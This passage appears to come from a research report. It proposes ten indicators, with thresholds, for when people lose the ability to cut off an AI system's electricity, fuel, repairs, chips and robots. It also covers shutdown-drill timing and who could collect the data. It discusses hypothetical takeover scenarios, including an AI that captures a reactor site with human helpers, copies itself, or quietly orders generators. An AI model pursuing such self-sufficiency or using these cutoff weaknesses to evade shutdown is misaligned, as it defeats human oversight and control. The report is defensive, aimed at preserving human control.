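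Automated weapons also use up batteries and explosives quickly, and people still load, repair and transport most of them. Cutting off those supplies could stop a drone force within weeks, unless the people who control the stores were helping it. Governments can also use drones and robots to retake a site without risking soldiers' lives, which might make them more willing to try. They can do this only if they still control the software that runs the machines, so a military that automates heavily has good reason to keep some weapons that people must aim and fire by hand.

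## Indicators that human leverage is ending

People could lose the power to cut off an AI system's supplies without any single event marking the change. The ten indicators in this table would make that loss easier to anticipate. Their thresholds are judgements based on the three-times test, not official standards. Early indicators would probably cross their thresholds while people still had other ways to stop an AI system, and late indicators only when few of those ways remained.

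| Indicator | Supply | Present value | Level that signals lost leverage | Warning | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frontier computing able to run at full load without the grid | Electricity | Under 24% | 50% | Early | Plants break down, and people can still cut off their gas |
| Days of fuel on site at full load | Fuel | 0.5–2, as backup diesel | 30 | Early | Fuel lasts ten times as long if a tenth of the chips run |
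| Robot share of data center repairs | Repair labour | Near zero; trials only | 95%, including pumps and power equipment | Early | Easy cable swaps can dominate the count |
| Days a fab runs unattended | New chips | Probably weeks | 365 | Late | Owners can time a trial to fall between services |
| Robot share of the labour in robot-making | Robots | Low | 95%, including parts | Late | Robots may do the assembly while people make the gearboxes |
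| Running hours between robot failures | Robots and their parts | No figure for the robots at BMW or ZhaoFeng | 2,000 | Early | A robot may do only one easy task |
| Humanoids in paid work | Physical labour | About 4,000 shipped to factories and warehouses in early 2026 | Several million | Early | Specialised robots may do the work instead |
| People needed to sustain today's AI systems | All labour | Tens of millions, a guess | 10,000 | Late | A total hides scarce specialists |
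| Time from detecting misconduct to a completed shutdown in a drill | Electricity and network access | 30 minutes at some Texas sites, by rule and not by drill | About 3 hours, if the AI could copy itself by then | Early | Staff expect the drill, and detection can take days |
| Share of AI chips at publicly listed sites | All | About two-thirds | Under 50% | Early | The share can rise just because researchers find more sites |

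### Present values and thresholds

On-site power has already passed Thomas's forecast for the end of 2026. By late November, Cleanview had counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Some of the increase may come from wider coverage, since Thomas studied 59 data centers, while the tracker described in Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* covers more than 100 gas plants.

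The 4.9 GW is 24% of the capacity of the sites on Epoch AI's list. The share of computing that could run at full load without the grid must be lower, because some of the plants serve other sites and some, like the one at Abilene, are too small for the site they serve. The threshold is 50% because above that level a grid cutoff would leave most frontier computing running.

Even a plant with enough rated capacity may not keep its data center running. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that turbines have cracked at Colossus and at small projects in the United Kingdom. Some developers have no maintenance experts and are calling power companies for help. In summer 2026, the gas plant at a Vantage data center in Virginia failed, and the site ran on diesel for nearly 24 hours. This is a rare real-world data point for the fuel indicator, though the site may have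 received deliveries during that time.

The fuel threshold is 30 days because an AI system that cut its power use to a tenth could make that fuel last 300 days, which should be long enough for its helpers to arrange another source.

Nobody is likely to learn by accident how long a fab can run without people. Planned Obsolescence makes a similar point about AI research. No company would hand its research over to AI systems that could only just manage it, so nobody would notice when they first became able to. A chipmaker has even less reason to try, since a failed trial could ruin thousands of wafers. It could run a smaller test by keeping people away from one group of machines for a week, then two, and recording what stopped. In a similar thought experiment, Cotra defines AI research as fully automated if firing the leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than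 25%.

The labour in robot-making is easier to measure in hours than as a percentage. Denain and Rivière report that RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. If each works 2,000 hours a year and the factory makes 6,000 robots, or 60% of its target, each robot will take

500 × 2,000 ÷ 6,000 = 167 hours

of human labour. The people who make its motors, gearboxes and sensors would add many more. An auditor could follow that number down towards zero without having to decide what share of the work a robot had done.

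The threshold for robot failures comes from Lee's example of a robot that breaks down every week. A million such robots would need 52 million repairs a year. A million robots that ran day and night and averaged 2,000 hours between failures would need about 4.4 million.

### Readings that matter together

The number of indicators that have crossed their thresholds would be a poor measure of how much control people still have, because cutting off a single supply that passes the three-times test can be enough to stop an AI system.

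The number of people an AI system needs can be a misleading measure of human leverage, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, robots do nearly all the work, including repairing the data center, running a fab and building more robots. The AI system needs fewer than 1,000 people, but its electricity comes from a gas plant with one pipeline and two days of stored fuel. In the second, robots are still clumsy and AI systems depend on millions of people, but the AI system has captured a site with its own reactors, and the reactor staff and guards support it.

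| Case | Supply cut | Time to effect | Replacement time | Holding time | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated site, one pipeline | Gas | 2 days | 45 days | 2 years | Yes |
| Automated site, one pipeline | Spare parts | 2 years | 6 months | 5 years | No |
| Automated site, one pipeline | New chips | 5 years | 1 year | 6 years | No |
| Reactor site, few robots | Reactor fuel | 3 years | 60 days | 5 years | No |
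| Reactor site, few robots | Technicians and parts | 18 months | 2 months | 5 years | No |
| Reactor site, few robots | New chips | 5 years | 8 years | 3 years | No |

At the automated site, people can shut the data center down on day 2 by closing the gas valve. The AI system's helpers need until day 45 to restore the supply, so people have 43 days to enter the site and disable the hardware. Being able to cut off one supply that the data center quickly fails without is enough to preserve human control, provided the AI system has no copy running elsewhere.

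Every cutoff fails at the reactor site, so people would have to force their way in or win over the reactor staff. The helpers can bring in gas generators long before the reactor fuel runs out and hire new technicians long before missed repairs cripple the site. The system can't replace its chips in time, but people abandon the ban two years before it would take effect. Nearly all the robot indicators would still look safe in this case, because they measure how much human labour AI needs, not whether the right people would withhold it.

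The robot indicators also depend on one another. At the failure rates Meta measured, a 1 GW site has about 112 hardware interruptions a day. If robots handled 95% of them and took four hours over each, they would work

112 × 0.95 × 4 = 426 hours a day,

which would keep 18 robots busy around the clock. If each robot broke down every 100 hours, the site would have about four broken robots a day to repair. At 2,000 hours between failures, it would have one about every five days. A high robot share of repairs therefore means little until the robots are reliable or can fix one another, and even then they need parts from somewhere.

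A slow response can waste any of these advantages. If officials need nine days to identify the responsible AI system, as OpenAI did in July 2026, the system has that long to copy itself or order generators before anyone closes a valve.

### What fast and slow forecasts predict

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids companies make. She also expects general-purpose robots to get noticeably better at handling small changes in their surroundings, and would push back her dates for the robot route if progress stalled. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. He would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

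Lee and Cotra differ over how much humanoids matter compared with other machines. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential, because specialised machines usually need someone to feed, unload or repair them. Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain as evidence for her view, whichever machines did the work. She accepts that the last few tasks may need humanoids or something more exotic.

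Neither of them put numbers on these signs, so the table gives rough readings that would fit each of their overall forecasts. The fast humanoid figures assume a surge in demand at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière do, and rapid growth after 2030. The slow ones use the market forecast of 500,000 shipments in 2030 and assume output stays level after that. They also assume that 18% of all humanoids work in factories and warehouses, the share of shipments that went there in early 2026. The other rows are looser guesses.

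| Indicator | Forecast | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids in paid work | Fast | 300,000 | 2–3 million | Tens of millions |
| | Slow | 60,000 | 200,000 | Under 1 million |
| Running hours between robot failures | Fast | 500 | 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
| | Slow | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Robot share of data center repairs | Fast | 20% | 80% | Over 99% |
| | Slow | 5% | 30% | 80–95% |
| Days a fab runs unattended | Fast | Weeks | Months | Over a year |
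| | Slow | Weeks | Weeks | Months |
| People needed to sustain today's AI systems | Fast | Tens of millions | Millions | Thousands or none |
| | Slow | Tens of millions | Tens of millions | Millions |

In 2028 the readings for fabs and for the number of people needed would be similar under both forecasts. Robot numbers and reliability would differ sooner, so they are the best early test of which forecast is right. By 2030, a fab that could run for months without anyone inside would be hard to reconcile with Lee's view. A high robot share of repairs would not count strongly against him, since he already expects machines to do most of the work. His forecast depends more on whether the few percent left to people keeps shrinking.

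In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra suggests that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that are slow to automate and automate them themselves. If an AI company bought a maker of chip equipment and started replacing its staff with robots, that would be evidence for her forecast, even if the industry's average level of automation had barely increased.

The growth of on-site power hardly depends on which of them is right, because developers are building it with ordinary technology. If every plant now under construction is running by the end of 2028, on-site capacity will total about 20.7 GW. That would be about half the capacity of the sites on Epoch AI's list if the sites' capacity doubles by then, or a quarter if it quadruples. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's main Texas campus alone will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. The first indicator could therefore come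 close to its threshold while people still do nearly all the repairs.

Cotra also describes a route to self-sufficiency through tiny self-copying machines. These indicators might not reveal it until it had succeeded, so reassuring readings on robots would not rule it out.

### False alarms

Announced capacity is the easiest figure to misread, because only about 4% of the 115 GW that developers have announced is operating. One Amazon project in West Texas accounts for 7.65 GW of the plans, more than the capacity of all the on-site gas plants now running. Thomas (2026), in *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants*, reports that the site will start without a connection to the Texas grid but that Amazon intends to connect it later. Sheldon Kimber, head of the power developer Intersect, told Latitude Media that the project pipeline is crowded "largely with trash", with many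 inexperienced teams offering little more than land near a gas supply.

But developers don't often cancel fossil-fuel plants once they appear in federal data. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) found that of the 51.6 GW planned at the start of 2025, developers had cancelled only 1.5 GW (2.9%) by the end of the year. That doesn't contradict Kimber, because many of the projects he has in mind may never reach that data, and a project can slip for years without anyone cancelling it. Capacity under construction is a much better guide than announcements or cancellations.

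Local opposition may stop some of these projects. Axios' *Future of Energy* reports that it is already challenging plans for large off-grid data centers. After the November 2026 elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause on new data centers. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* puts the planned capacity in those states at 158.6 GW. A pause would not necessarily improve human control. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants to hold up data centers until they meet conditions that include bringing their own energy, so the state could end up with fewer data centers but more of them able to run without the grid.

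Publicity about factories without workers also calls for caution. A factory that runs overnight with nobody inside may have a repair crew on call. It would be more useful to know how long the factory ran before anyone had to go in, and who fixed the machines. Output targets can also mislead. RoboFab aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière put its current output at around 150 to 500.

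Robots bought for display, research or entertainment inflate shipment figures without replacing any workers. Repeat orders from factories that paid full price would be better evidence of useful work, since a company may buy its first few robots with a subsidy or for publicity. Falling prices don't by themselves show that robots can replace workers. Chinese makers sell basic four-legged robots for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges, but these robots have no hands and can't do maintenance jobs such as replacing a pump.

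An important change may not make the news. One of the largest on-site gas plants in operation started up in 2026 with almost no media attention, according to Cleanview.

### Who could collect the missing data

Many air permits already list the model and capacity of each on-site engine or turbine, but they are less useful for identifying who will use the electricity. Texas issued the permit for Amazon's 35 turbines in January 2026, but Amazon did not confirm until August that it had bought the site. Permits also set a maximum, so a site may use less power than its permit allows. VoltaGrid's permit for Shackelford County covers nearly twice the planned capacity of the campus's computing equipment, so some of the engines are probably spares.

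Cleanview's tracker comes closer to measuring the first indicator. It lists a plant's firm output, the power the plant can actually deliver to its data center, where a developer or permit discloses it. Cleanview and Epoch AI could combine this with Epoch AI's estimates of each site's power needs to work out which sites can run at full load without the grid, and update the results every few months.

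Federal energy data may miss the sites that matter most. The US Energy Information Administration collects annual and monthly reports on existing and planned generators, which Taylor and Reolfi used for their study. Those reports have traditionally covered grid-connected plants, so the owner of a fully off-grid plant may not have to file one. A reader commenting on Cleanview's account of the Shackelford permit said that such campuses in Texas can register as private networks, which keeps both their generation and their demand out of ERCOT's forecasts. Congress or the agency could close the federal gap by requiring a report from any large generator that serves a data center.

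Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main risks. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing disclosed its exposure to gas prices and pipeline limits. Such filings can show that a company depends on a supply, but rarely show how long a particular site could operate without it.

For stored fuel, a US law on chemical hazards is more helpful. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act requires most sites that hold more than 10,000 pounds of a hazardous chemical, which includes diesel, to report the amount to state and local officials each year. Ten thousand pounds is only about 1,400 gallons. Diesel generators burn roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 100 MW data center would use

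100 × 70 × 24 = 168,000 gallons a day.

Anyone with the report and the site's power demand could work out how many days its diesel would last.

Companies hold most of the data on repairs and robots. Data center operators record hardware repairs and could note whether a person, a remotely operated robot or an autonomous one did the work. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, already surveys robot makers on how many machines they sell and could also ask about running hours, breakdowns and human interventions. The US Commerce Department has subsidised new American fabs and could require recipients of future subsidies to provide data on staffing and unattended operation.

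Cotra proposes a larger project to count the people in AI's supply chain by mapping every step, including TSMC and power plants, and recording what people and robots each do there. Researchers could make a first estimate from government economic tables. They would trace what data centers and chipmakers buy from other industries, then multiply each purchase by the number of workers per dollar of that industry's output. This would estimate how many people AI uses now. To find out how many it could not do without, researchers would need interviews and tests at individual sites, which could also show which specialists would be hardest to replace.

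Shutdown drills need several parties to take part. An AI company could simulate an alert without warning its staff and time how long they and the site operator take to disconnect the machines. ERCOT could run similar drills at sites that must already be able to stop drawing grid power within 30 minutes, though it would have to check that their backup generators had stopped too. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Those reports could help show how long companies take to notice a problem, but the law does not require drills. Governors who have promised to pause data centers until new rules are in place could use those rules to require drills and fuel reports.

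AI companies could also watch for AI systems trying to become more self-sufficient, which is the behaviour these indicators are meant to anticipate. Cotra argues that a system trying to take over would do this, and that people could look for signs of it. An agent that ordered generators or spare parts nobody had asked for, or quietly arranged a second site to run on, would warrant immediate investigation even if all ten indicators still looked safe.
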